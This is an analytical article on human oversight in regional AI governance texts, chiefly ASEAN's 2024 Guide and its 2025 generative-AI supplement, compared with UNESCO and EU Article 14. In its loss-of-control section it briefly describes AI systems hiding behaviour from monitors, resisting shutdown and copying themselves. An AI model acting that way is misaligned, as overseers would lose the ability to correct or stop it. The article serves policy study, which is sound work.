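# Human oversight in the AI frameworks of ASEAN, the African Union and Latin America

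## What human oversight means, and what the three regional texts are

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people watch an AI system, understand its outputs and can correct, override or stop it. Most government guidelines and laws on AI include some version of this idea. Three regions had to decide what it would mean for them, explicitly or by omission, when each adopted its first common text on AI. Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean signed the Santiago Declaration (*Declaración de Santiago*, 2023) in October 2023. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, and the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) followed that July.

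All three regions fall within the Global South, a loose name for the very different countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and much of Asia. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people who use general-purpose AI above 50% in Singapore and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government whose citizens mostly do not use the technology yet has good reason to write about access, skills and investment before it writes about restraint. Whether it then leaves aside the danger that people could lose control of AI depends on the meaning of "control", a word officials and researchers use for several different things.

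### One benefits decision, and who controls it

A welfare office might use software to review payments. The software compares what a claimant declared with tax and employer records, finds a mismatch and recommends that the office stop the payment. The officer who opens the case can approve the recommendation with one click, or she can read the file, notice that the tax record belongs to another person with the same name, and reject the recommendation.

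Her presence amounts to oversight only if she can see which records the software relied on, knows what kinds of error it tends to make, and has time to look. She also needs the authority to overrule the software without answering to a manager who counts closed cases. Someone in the office must be able to switch it off if large numbers of the mismatches turn out to be wrong. Otherwise the software in effect makes the decisions, even though a person signs them.

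Habit also makes it harder for her to check the system. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* analyses the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, known as automation bias. An officer who has approved two hundred sound recommendations in a row has little reason to read the file behind the next one. The European Commission's draft guidance on the EU's AI Act applies this concern to hiring software. According to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a briefing for employers, the test under that guidance is how much the system actually influences the decision, and an employer does not necessarily escape the rules for high-risk systems just because a human formally makes the final decision.

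Institutional oversight is supervision by a board, regulator or court over those who build or use AI. The agency's board may order an audit of the software's error rate, a data protection regulator may inspect it, and a court may hear the claimant's appeal. Boards and regulators seldom look at a single file, but they can deal with problems that the officer cannot, such as a pattern of errors in one district or the terms of the supplier's contract. These institutions also depend on the officer. A court sees only the cases that claimants bring, and an auditor can read only the records that the office kept.

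A government may also lack control of the software itself. If a foreign company built it and runs it in a data centre abroad, the company can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. A government that can neither inspect nor replace the software has little leverage over these decisions. AI sovereignty is a state's or region's ability to build, run and govern the AI it depends on without relying on foreign firms or governments.

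Sovereignty over an AI system and human oversight of it can each exist without the other. A ministry can own the servers, the data and the code and still let the software stop payments without human review, while an office using a foreign product can check every output. A government's promise of sovereignty is therefore no evidence that it has provided for oversight. Sovereignty may still help, since a regulator who cannot obtain the supplier's logs and documentation has very little information to work with.

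### Loss of control

None of the failures in the welfare office is a loss of control as AI safety researchers use the term. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from current cases in which systems produce outputs that their developers or users did not intend. If the officer approves a wrong recommendation, a family may go without rent money, which can do grave harm, but the agency can still reverse the decision, repay the family and turn the software off. In a loss-of-control scenario, nobody is in a position to take equivalent steps, and this distinguishes the two cases more than the size of the harm does.

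Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to occur together. Systems would need to be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding their behaviour from monitors and resisting shutdown. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do damage, which depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is and what the system can reach and has permission to do. Software that reads tax records and writes a recommendation barely meets the third condition, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing could in principle make copies of itself.

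Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) similarly reports that in certain scenarios current systems have used limited capabilities that undermine control.

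These researchers are mostly concerned with active loss of control, in which a system itself undermines the people in charge of it. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so much that they can no longer take it back. Bengio and colleagues mention the passive form in a note and concentrate on the active one, while the *Singapore Consensus* definition includes both. One welfare office that approves recommendations unread is an administrative failure. But if ministries, banks and hospitals all did so for years, and the staff who knew how to do the work by hand retired, a government might be unable in practice to take the work back. Rules about human checkers are directly relevant to that danger. They do much less against the active form, because a checker can hardly correct what a system successfully conceals from her.

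The concept is not new to the three regions. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so the nominations suggest familiarity with the idea rather than agreement with it.

### Three texts without the force of law

All three regional texts are soft law, meaning guides, strategies and declarations in which governments state commitments that nobody can enforce in court. A claimant whose payment the office wrongly stopped could not sue under any of them, though she may have a case under her country's administrative or data protection law. Soft law can still have effects, because legislators borrow its wording and ministries can write it into purchasing contracts. ASEAN encourages local authorities to refer to its Guide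 when they make policy. In her foreword to the African strategy, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, urged countries to speed up its "domestication", meaning its adoption into national policy and law.

| Text | Who adopted it | When | For whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration | Ministers and senior officials of 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries | 23–24 October 2023 | The signatory governments | Political declaration, not enforceable |
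| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN, through its digital ministers | February 2024 | Organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" (non-generative) AI, with some recommendations for governments | Voluntary; does not replace national law |
| Continental AI Strategy | Executive Council of the African Union | 18–19 July 2024 | The African Union Commission, member states, companies and development partners | Strategy; depends on national adoption |

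ASEAN and the African Union are standing organisations with defined memberships and regular meetings where members can follow up on a text. ASEAN had ten members when it endorsed the Guide and has had eleven since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025; the African Union has 55. The Latin American process is a series of ministerial summits with no such organisation behind it. Two outside bodies support the summits: UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), issued at the second summit, credits both with backing the first. A third summit met in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *Declaración de Santiago*.

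Membership is also looser. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists the 20 signatories in Santiago, including Argentina, Brazil, Saint Lucia and Suriname, out of 33 states in the region. The ministers set up a Chile-led working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI, and agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support it for two years. Until such a council exists, the process depends on whichever governments take on the work.

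Each text's audience shaped what it could contain about oversight. ASEAN wrote mainly for companies and could match the degree of human involvement to the risk of a decision, in terms that an employer like the welfare office could apply. The ministers in Santiago wrote for one another and included human oversight and decision in a long list of principles. The African Union addressed governments and investors across a continent and devoted much of its strategy to the capabilities and institutions they should build.

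### Two yardsticks: UNESCO and the EU AI Act

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, is the most natural standard for comparing the three texts because their drafters already knew it. ASEAN's drafters consulted it, together with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The ministers in Santiago welcomed it in their preamble and credited it in a footnote for their list of principles. The African strategy is linked to it through UNESCO's technical support and the several UNESCO staff listed among the strategy's contributors.

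The clause on "human oversight and determination" has two paragraphs. Paragraph 35 asks states to ensure that a person or existing legal entity can be held ethically and legally responsible for an AI system at every stage of its life cycle. Oversight accordingly includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI "in limited contexts" for efficacy, provided that the decision to do so remains theirs. An AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to it.

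Paragraph 26 reserves the final decision to a human where the decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. Under paragraph 38, a claimant should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects her rights, and to make her case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. Paragraph 43 adds audits and protection for whistle-blowers, and paragraph 46 covers sovereignty, including the right of states to regulate data generated in or passing through their territories.

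This yardstick is strong on responsibility but weak on powers. The text makes clear that somebody must answer for the stopped payment. It is much less clear about what the officer must be able to do before the payment stops, since the correction in paragraph 38 comes only after a claimant has complained. Whether paragraph 26 would help the claimant depends on whether losing a month's income counts as hard to reverse, and a family facing eviction and a ministry's lawyers might disagree about that. Neither paragraph of the oversight clause includes a power to halt a system. The instrument is also soft law, which states apply "on a voluntary basis".

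The EU AI Act, a binding regulation, is far more specific. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* applies to high-risk systems, the class for which the Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

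- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This comes close to the officer's list of needs, but it leaves out time and protection from the manager who counts closed cases, because the article deals mainly with how providers design and supply the system rather than with how an office treats its staff. Laux and Ruschemeier point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing automation bias. The EU went further for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. At least two competent people must separately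 confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also assumes that a system will stop when someone presses the button. The EU addresses systems that might not stop in a separate, voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is a lower threshold than the one Bengio and colleagues use, since it does not require that regaining control be nearly impossible. Because the EU covers this risk outside Article 14, a region could copy the article word for word and still have nothing on active loss of control.

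Article 14 also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the assessment of eligibility for public benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A welfare office in the EU that already runs its software when the rules begin to apply has until 2 August 2030, the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force,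 application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended law.

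## The ASEAN Guide of 2024: matching human involvement to risk

Of the three regional texts, ASEAN's Guide comes closest to a working procedure, because an organisation can use it to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. ASEAN wrote it for "traditional" AI, meaning systems that recommend, filter or predict. A later supplement deals with generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. The Guide excludes military systems, but its stated scope, "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", leaves unclear whether it covers software with both civilian and military uses. Use of the Guide is voluntary.

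The guide focuses on traditional AI, but one of the two illustrations in its chapter on human involvement comes from Singapore's guidelines for government products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that the method suits any system that makes or informs decisions.

### Oversight among the seven principles

The Guide opens with seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. It covers parts of human oversight under several headings rather than making it a separate principle.

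The firmest wording comes under safety. Deployers should take precautions so that people can intervene to prevent harm when a system makes an unsafe decision, or so that the system can safely disengage itself. This wording allows a deployer to rely on automatic disengagement instead of human intervention. ASEAN's example is a self-driving car, whose driver should be able to return to manual driving easily at any time.

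ASEAN's accountability principle calls for "human accountability and control" in the design, development and deployment of AI systems, and holds deployers accountable for the decisions those systems make. The rest of the principle covers reporting lines, staff who act with integrity and the duty to document and correct errors. Like UNESCO's clause, the principle explains who is responsible for a bad decision but doesn't describe what control consists of. The fairness principle gives human checks on algorithms and their outputs as an example of a safeguard against discrimination.

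The principle of human-centricity adds little to human oversight. It covers human well-being, the protection of vulnerable people, job losses, and "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. ASEAN suggests testing a system on a small, varied group of internal users, but the principle gives no one the power to correct or stop the system, so a company could follow all of it with software that no employee can overrule.

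The Guide also provides for institutional oversight, mostly within the organisation. A company may set up an ethics board with members from law, technology and other fields, and may refer riskier systems to a more senior body. At Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, a management committee must vet all AI-related processes and decisions. In Singapore's government, teams may experiment freely with language-model products but need approval from a central working group before testing one on outside users, and again before full release. ASEAN concedes that a dedicated board may be too burdensome for a small company. It proposes no outside body to review these committees' decisions.

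### From a commercial objective to a level of involvement

Under the Guide's method, deployers first state a commercial objective for the system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and check it against the seven principles. They then weigh the objective against the risks, guided by the company's values. They should also consider local norms, since a product may be acceptable in one Southeast Asian country and offensive in another.

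Next, the deployer rates the probability and severity of the possible harm. ASEAN suggests also asking how many people it could reach, because some harms appear only at scale. For example, if enough investors follow the same stock-picking software, they may all buy and sell together and make the market more volatile. Relevant factors include damage to people's lives and livelihoods, breaches of privacy, threats to the integrity of markets, and whether a harm lasts.

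The Guide provides no numerical scales. The meaning of harm varies by sector, and ASEAN expects a hospital to treat an error as severe more readily than an online shop would. This flexibility makes the method usable across very different economies, but two companies could rate the same system differently and both claim to have followed the Guide.

Before choosing a level of involvement, the deployer considers whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether anyone can reverse it and obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a person to take part. Nobody can approve each order in high-speed trading, for instance. The deployer then chooses among three arrangements:

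- **Human-in-the-loop.** The system only recommends, and a person makes each decision.
- **Human-over-the-loop.** The system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene when it misbehaves, meets an unexpected event or threatens harm. The person can also change its settings while it runs.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The system decides and acts without human intervention, and there is no option of override.

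Whichever arrangement the organisation picks, it should record how the system and its users behave for audit, and repeat the assessment as the model and its uses change.

### A diagnosis aid, and the reviewer who stops looking

Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients are at risk of cardiac arrest, so that warnings are faster and more consistent. The potential harm is severe and irreversible because a missed case may kill the patient. Human review is feasible because a doctor examines the patient anyway. ASEAN uses diagnosis as an example of human-in-the-loop oversight, in which the software predicts and the doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

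Under the ASEAN Guide, the doctor needs to understand which factors drove the prediction, such as age or blood pressure, well enough to judge whether it is accurate, fair and safe. She should take the time to make that judgement rather than accept the prediction for the sake of efficiency. The deployer should also consider whether the prediction is her only input or one of a dozen, since a doctor with no other evidence has little to check it against.

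For "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can readily explain, the ASEAN Guide accepts substitutes for an explanation, such as documentation that the system gives the same result in the same circumstances. This is weak support for a doctor, because a system can consistently repeat the same mistake. It does not give her the reason she would need to doubt a prediction about a particular patient.

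The Guide then warns that the doctor may fall into automation bias, or "rubber stamping", like the welfare officer who stops reading the files. The warning is sound, but ASEAN does not fully work out what it implies for the method.

The number of wrong predictions that affect patients depends on how often the system errs and how often the doctor misses the error. If a tool errs in 50 of every 10,000 cases and doctors catch nine errors in ten, 5 wrong predictions get past them. If habit has made the doctors less attentive and they catch only one in ten, 45 do. The hospital has a human in the loop in both cases, and its paperwork may look the same. If the developer halves the tool's error rate but doctors respond by relaxing and catch only one error in ten, an average of 22.5 errors get through, over four times as many as when attentive doctors used the worse tool.

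These figures are illustrative. The miss rate will differ with the task, the workload and the way the software presents its results, and ASEAN cites no study of it alongside the warning. Still, the figures show a gap in the matrix, which does not specify whether a deployer should rate the probability of harm before or after accounting for the errors a reviewer is expected to catch. A hospital that assumes a vigilant doctor will place the tool in a lower-risk cell than it should.

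The Guide recommends that staff learn a system's limitations and how to interpret its outputs, and a checklist in its annex includes a question on whether people in governance roles have adequate training and resources. For safety-critical systems, the annex suggests a design in which the software flags cases where it is significantly unsure and passes them to a person. This would reduce the doctor's load and direct her attention, but the software would not flag errors it made with high confidence. The Guide does not suggest testing the reviewers, for example by slipping known errors into their queue. A hospital could at least check whether its doctors ever disagree with the tool by using the audit records that the Guide recommends.

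### The rare catastrophe

The method gives a less clear answer for software that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. If engineers think a serious failure is very unlikely but would black out hospitals and water pumps for days, the severity of harm is high but its probability is low.

The ASEAN Guide classes a system as high-risk if it has high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. It says people should control such systems closely, so that they cannot independently make decisions with unintended or dangerous outcomes. A little further on, however, it recommends human-in-the-loop "in general" for systems with both high severity and high probability of harm.

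| Severity and probability of harm | Under the "and/or" sentence | Under the "and" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High severity, high probability | Close human control | Human-in-the-loop |
| High severity, low probability (the grid) | Close human control | No recommendation |
| Low severity, high probability | Close human control | No recommendation |
| Low severity, low probability | Not high-risk; the system may run with minimal intervention | No recommendation |

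One could reconcile them by reading close control as the general requirement for three of the four cells, and human-in-the-loop as the specific form it takes in the worst one. The grid operator could then use human-over-the-loop, with engineers who watch the software and can take over. But the software would still act independently until somebody intervened, which the high-risk tier seems intended to prevent. Both a cautious operator and a cost-conscious one could find support in the text.

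The "and/or" sentence has the opposite fault for harms that are likely but trivial. Read literally, it would place an online shop that often recommends products nobody wants under close human control, yet product recommendation is ASEAN's own example of human-out-of-the-loop. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), judges the same case by severity alone. Because customers can ignore a bad recommendation, the shop can consider leaving people out of the loop. The "and/or" reading also puts three of the matrix's four cells under close human control and leaves only one for minimal risk. The Guide's medium tier, which allows either full or supervisory control, therefore has no cell and must apply to ratings somewhere between high and low.

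Severity should probably count for more than the matrix suggests. A shop can learn from its frequent small errors and correct them, but a grid operator may get no useful warning before a severe failure, and its estimate of a low probability may rest on very few observations. ASEAN lists reversibility among the factors to weigh but gives no rule for when it should outweigh a low probability. Anyone who thinks loss of control over AI is unlikely would also have to put it in the matrix's low-probability, high-severity cell.

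If the grid software has to react within a fraction of a second, no engineer can approve each action, and the Guide does not explain what should happen when the risk calls for a person but the work is too fast for one. The annex again has the most useful text. For safety-critical systems, it asks how staff will be able to take control or whether the system can safely disengage itself, and suggests that deployers consider whether a graceful shutdown or a return to a safe state is necessary and feasible. On a power grid, disengaging the software could itself cause the blackout unless something else can balance the load. The annex elsewhere suggests considering back-up systems, which this operator would need for any stop button to be usable.

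### A category without an override

The human-out-of-the-loop approach is hard to reconcile with the safety principle, since people cannot intervene in decisions they have no way to override. The "or" in that principle allows the system to disengage itself instead. This works when designers can specify in advance what makes a decision unsafe, as with a machine that halts when a sensor fails. It does not help when the system misjudges its own situation, which is when a deployer would most want a person with the power to act.

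Overriding a decision is different from switching off the system. A shop that cannot review each recommendation can still withdraw the software if it starts to promote dangerous goods. ASEAN may have assumed this, since it wants deployers to monitor every system after release, but its definition of the category does not preserve the power to withdraw a system. The Guide could have fixed this with one clause stating that an organisation must always be able to stop a system, even where nobody checks its individual decisions.

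The call for "human accountability and control" raises a similar problem. A company can remain accountable for decisions its software makes alone, but whether it retains control depends on its earlier choices about what the system may do and when it must stop.

The chapter on communication with users suggests that ASEAN expected some weighty decisions to be fully autonomous. Where such a decision may significantly affect someone, ASEAN thinks it reasonable to offer a review by a person. If deployers applied the matrix strictly, they would leave few such decisions to machines, because the significant impact should have led them to keep a person involved. The review also comes after the decision, which may be soon enough for a refused loan but is too late to prevent a physical injury.

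### What ASEAN took from Singapore

The matrix and the three loop categories match those in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) almost word for word. The steps also follow the same order, from commercial objective to risk to level of involvement. PDPC had added reversibility and feasibility as factors in this second edition of its framework. ASEAN also adapted the risk assessment template in its annex from PDPC's companion guide. In this part of the Guide, ten governments with very different economies endorsed a method that the regulator in Singapore, the richest of the ten countries, had written for companies there.

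ASEAN's additions mostly strengthen Singapore's section on human involvement, which contains neither the three risk tiers nor the warning about automation bias. ASEAN also replaced Singapore's example of human-over-the-loop, a driver using satellite navigation who picks another route to avoid congestion, with a self-driving car whose driver must keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. The newer example better shows how demanding supervision can be.

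PDPC's older text is clearer than ASEAN's on two points. First, PDPC rates harm to the individual about whom an organisation makes a decision, which clearly includes a welfare claimant. ASEAN refers to "users and individuals involved in the AI system lifecycle", which does not clearly cover a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, although its safety principle does mention pedestrians. Second, PDPC's method itself includes advice on safety-critical systems. Organisations should ensure that a person can take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system can shut down safely where human control is impossible. ASEAN gives comparable advice in the safety principle, the chapter on operations and the annex, but not in the passage on how a deployer chooses among the three loops.

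Singapore's PDPC also excluded from its own text the risk of catastrophic failure from cyber-attacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. This exclusion matters for the power grid. ASEAN did not repeat it. Under ASEAN's security principle, deployers should have incident response plans, but the guide does not connect these plans to the choice of how much human involvement to require.

PDPC's case studies show how companies applied the categories. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to banks, used two arrangements for one product. It chose human-in-the-loop for interpreting the results, because this takes legal expertise and a wrong answer would be costly. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, because clients differ on whether they prefer false alarms or missed cases. DBS, a Singaporean bank, used the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and, according to Computer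 Weekly, adopted human-over-the-loop.

Grab, a ride-hailing company, left people out of the loop when it assigned drivers to trips. It had to make more than 5,000 assignments a minute, too many for anyone to review, and reasoned that a poor match causes little or no harm to life. Its staff kept the model under continuous review. But a driver's income depends on the trips she receives, and ASEAN's list of factors includes livelihoods as well as lives. A company that gave weight to livelihoods might rate the severity higher and at least give drivers someone to complain to. ASEAN does not discuss this question. Its study of Gojek, an Indonesian company that also uses AI to match drivers with orders, covers how promotions are allocated to customers.

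The illustrations in ASEAN's chapter on human involvement are less informative than Singapore's. In one, the consulting firm EY classes its models as high, medium or low risk and assigns "appropriate" oversight to each. In the other, the Singapore government's guidelines focus on robustness tests and query limits. Neither gives the loop category chosen for a particular system, so readers cannot see how the matrix was applied to a difficult case.

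### The business-friendly draft

The approach was controversial before ASEAN published it. According to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, a confidential draft was circulating among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, in October 2023. EU officials had toured Asia earlier that year to persuade governments to adopt rules like their own. The draft was voluntary and, unlike the EU's AI Act, had no category of unacceptable risk. The final Guide has no such category either, and even for its highest risk tier it calls for human control rather than a ban.

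Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. One described the Guide as "guardrails" and added, "We still want innovation." Technology executives argued that a light approach would limit the compliance burden in a region with already complicated laws. IBM's vice president for government affairs in Asia welcomed the draft's similarity to voluntary American guidance. The Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, thought the two regions could bridge their differences on basic human rights principles, and a European Commission spokesperson denied seeking full harmonisation.

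Commentators read the result as a pursuit of regional interests. DW's *AI regulations* (2024) describes a light-touch approach in which governments restrain the worst uses of AI and still benefit from its spread. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) concludes that ASEAN put its own development first and sided with none of the great powers, even though American companies had seen the draft. Neither reading shows that ASEAN ignored oversight, since business liked the draft but the final Guide still has a whole chapter on human involvement. The commercial priority shows in how much the Guide leaves to the company, which sets the objective, defines the harm, rates its own system and selects the level of supervision.

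In the most detailed defence of the Guide, *From Paper to Practice*, Kristina Fong (2024), an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, argues that a light touch suits a region with no central legislature and very uneven regulatory capacity. She praises ASEAN for encouraging circuit-breaker mechanisms that let people take over from a harmful system. But she also reports that ASEAN put business innovation ahead of other considerations when it released the Guide, and warns that its main weakness, voluntary use, could leave it ineffective. Her account of the drafting mentions consultation with member states, ASEAN's partner governments and industry, but not with patients, drivers, benefit claimants or others about whom such systems make decisions.

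Cost may limit the Guide's effect as much as its voluntary status does. Human review requires trained staff, and Fong cites data protection research showing that the smallest firms pay the most per employee for compliance. She also cites an estimate that the Asia-Pacific region is short of 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals, out of a global shortage of four million. Firms' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can cope. In a Cisco survey, 71% of large organisations in Indonesia rated themselves moderately or fully prepared for AI, against 48% in Singapore, while an index of government readiness put Singapore well ahead. The survey recorded managers' opinions of their own companies, so it may measure optimism as much as capacity.

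Fong suggests classifying risks by relative harm, so that governments can introduce safeguards in stages and concentrate any binding rules on sectors such as finance and healthcare. She also proposes legal remedies for people harmed by AI, but notes that these depend on courts and regulators that some member states lack. ASEAN's high-income members have an average percentile rank of 89.0 on the World Bank's measure of the rule of law, compared with 57.5 for its upper-middle-income members. Where courts are weak, people harmed by AI would depend largely on companies choosing to follow the Guide.

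## ASEAN's texts since 2025: generative AI, alignment research and a safety network

ASEAN's digital ministers approved the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* in January 2025, according to Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn's *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*. The Expanded Guide supplements the 2024 Guide and is also voluntary. It is written for officials rather than companies. Its recommendations are for regional policymakers, and it gives no advice to national governments. Most of the recommendations are for ASEAN to convene people, share practice or write further guidance.

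They fall under nine headings:

| Area | What ASEAN would explore |
|---|---|
| Accountability | A common understanding of who is responsible for what among developers, cloud providers, deployers and users |
| Data | Shared datasets in regional languages; a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Regional safety guidelines; common rules on what developers disclose to deployers |
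| Incident reporting | Shared definitions of incidents and of how to track and report them |
| Testing and assurance | Regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Programmes to find vulnerabilities; exchange of information on attacks |
| Content provenance | Shared practice on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material |
| Safety and alignment research and development | Forums where researchers and safety institutes exchange results |
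| AI for public good | A collection of good examples; public education |

### Responsibility, incidents and tests

A company that uses generative AI often rents a model from a developer, runs it on another firm's servers and lets its own staff write the instructions. ASEAN recognises that control may shift among these parties. It repeats the 2024 demand for "human accountability and control" and suggests borrowing the approach used in cloud computing, where contracts divide duties between provider and customer.

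Such a division would help an injured customer find out who is responsible for a mistake. Oversight also depends on who can act. The company can stop its staff from using a faulty assistant, but usually only the developer can repair the underlying model or withdraw it everywhere. ASEAN leaves that question to a future voluntary framework.

Incident reporting can show that faults in different organisations come from the same model. Suppose a bank in Manila and a hospital in Hanoi use assistants built on the same foreign model, and both assistants begin to send messages that nobody approved. If each organisation logs a local software fault, neither learns that the model is the common cause. ASEAN wants shared terms for such events and suggests matching the burden of reporting to their severity. It does not require anyone to report, and it does not name a regional body to receive the reports.

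ASEAN also describes an incident as a failure that causes sufficiently severe harm. An unauthorised message that did no damage might not qualify, although it could be the best early warning that operators are losing control of a system. ASEAN encourages organisations to report vulnerabilities before anything goes wrong, and a company could treat the message as one, but ASEAN discusses vulnerabilities mainly as a cybersecurity issue.

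ASEAN favours testing by independent assessors, but concedes that reliable methods are still unfinished and that there are too few assessors. Its main example is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Moonshot scores a model's answers to sets of questions, automates attempts to provoke inappropriate output and reports the results in terms managers can understand. This gives a board information about the whole system, which someone reviewing single decisions does not get. The tests ASEAN describes do not cover whether a system accepts correction or stops on command.

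### What ASEAN means by alignment

Researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. ASEAN uses the word in a heading but doesn't define it. It comes closest to a definition in an earlier, short passage on "frontier and systemic risks for future consideration", where it describes misalignment as a longer-term concern that "agentic, self-improving AI systems", able to work without human oversight, might pursue goals in a way that harms human interests. An agentic system, or AI agent, carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one request.

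The same passage covers "controllability" and notes that experts disagree about when and whether AI could become "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint". ASEAN's 2024 method for choosing a level of human involvement contains nothing similar. But the Expanded Guide names only the outcome of active loss of control and does not describe how it might happen, since it does not mention systems that hide their behaviour from monitors, copy themselves or resist being switched off.

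ASEAN then reports a "broad consensus" that current technology cannot pose such risks. Its sources include the 2024 interim edition of the international scientific report led by Bengio. The 2026 edition reports early signs of such capabilities. ASEAN's main point still holds, but the evidence behind it has changed. The Expanded Guide calls for continued study but sets no date or event that would require officials to review the question.

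ASEAN proposes to bring researchers together, help them agree on regional priorities and connect member states' AI safety institutes with one another and with international discussions. This is a reasonable first step because, as ASEAN acknowledges, specialists still debate how to guarantee a system's behaviour. However, the proposal includes no steps for a ministry to take if a system misbehaves in the meantime.

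The material under the safety principle is more practical and mentions two training techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a model's answers help train it. In Constitutional AI, other AI models supply much of that feedback, using criteria that people have written. Both techniques move human influence from single outputs to the system's overall behaviour. However, these people work for the developer, and few of the models that Southeast Asian companies rent come from developers that ASEAN's members supervise.

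### The loops stay as they were

The Expanded Guide does not use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. ASEAN states that its 2024 definitions and practices continue to apply unless it specifies otherwise, so all three categories still stand, including human-out-of-the-loop, which has no human override. But the categories suit systems that produce one decision at a time.

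A small furniture exporter might use an AI agent that reads an order, picks a timber supplier, bargains by email and pays a deposit. If the owner must approve every message, she saves little time, but if she approves only the payment, the agent has by then chosen the supplier and perhaps made promises on her behalf. She could reasonably call this second arrangement human-in-the-loop or human-over-the-loop. Advice on which steps need approval, and which she could undo, would be more useful to her than the label.

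She would also have less to check the agent against than the doctor in ASEAN's diagnosis example. The Expanded Guide acknowledges that generative systems can give inconsistent results and do not behave deterministically. This undermines ASEAN's 2024 position that documented repeatability could stand in for an explanation. The guide suggests tracing how a system was built and used, but says this "may also have its limits". It lists human moderation and continuous monitoring as good deployment practices but does not say what the moderator may stop.

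Four case studies accompany the text. Two cover language models, PhoGPT in Vietnam and ThaiLLM in Thailand, whose backers want better performance in the local language. ThaiLLM's backers also want to rely less on foreign AI, which is an AI sovereignty goal. The third covers Project Moonshot, and the fourth covers the consulting firm Accenture, which assesses the risk of each use of AI and has trained staff across its workforce. None of the four describes an employee overriding or halting a system.

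### From a declaration to a network

Ministers approved the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap*, which covers 2025 to 2030, alongside the Expanded Guide. Kao presented both as practical tools for member states. He also presented a planned safety network as a way to carry out the Roadmap. The network would give ASEAN's voluntary principles an organisation to promote them.

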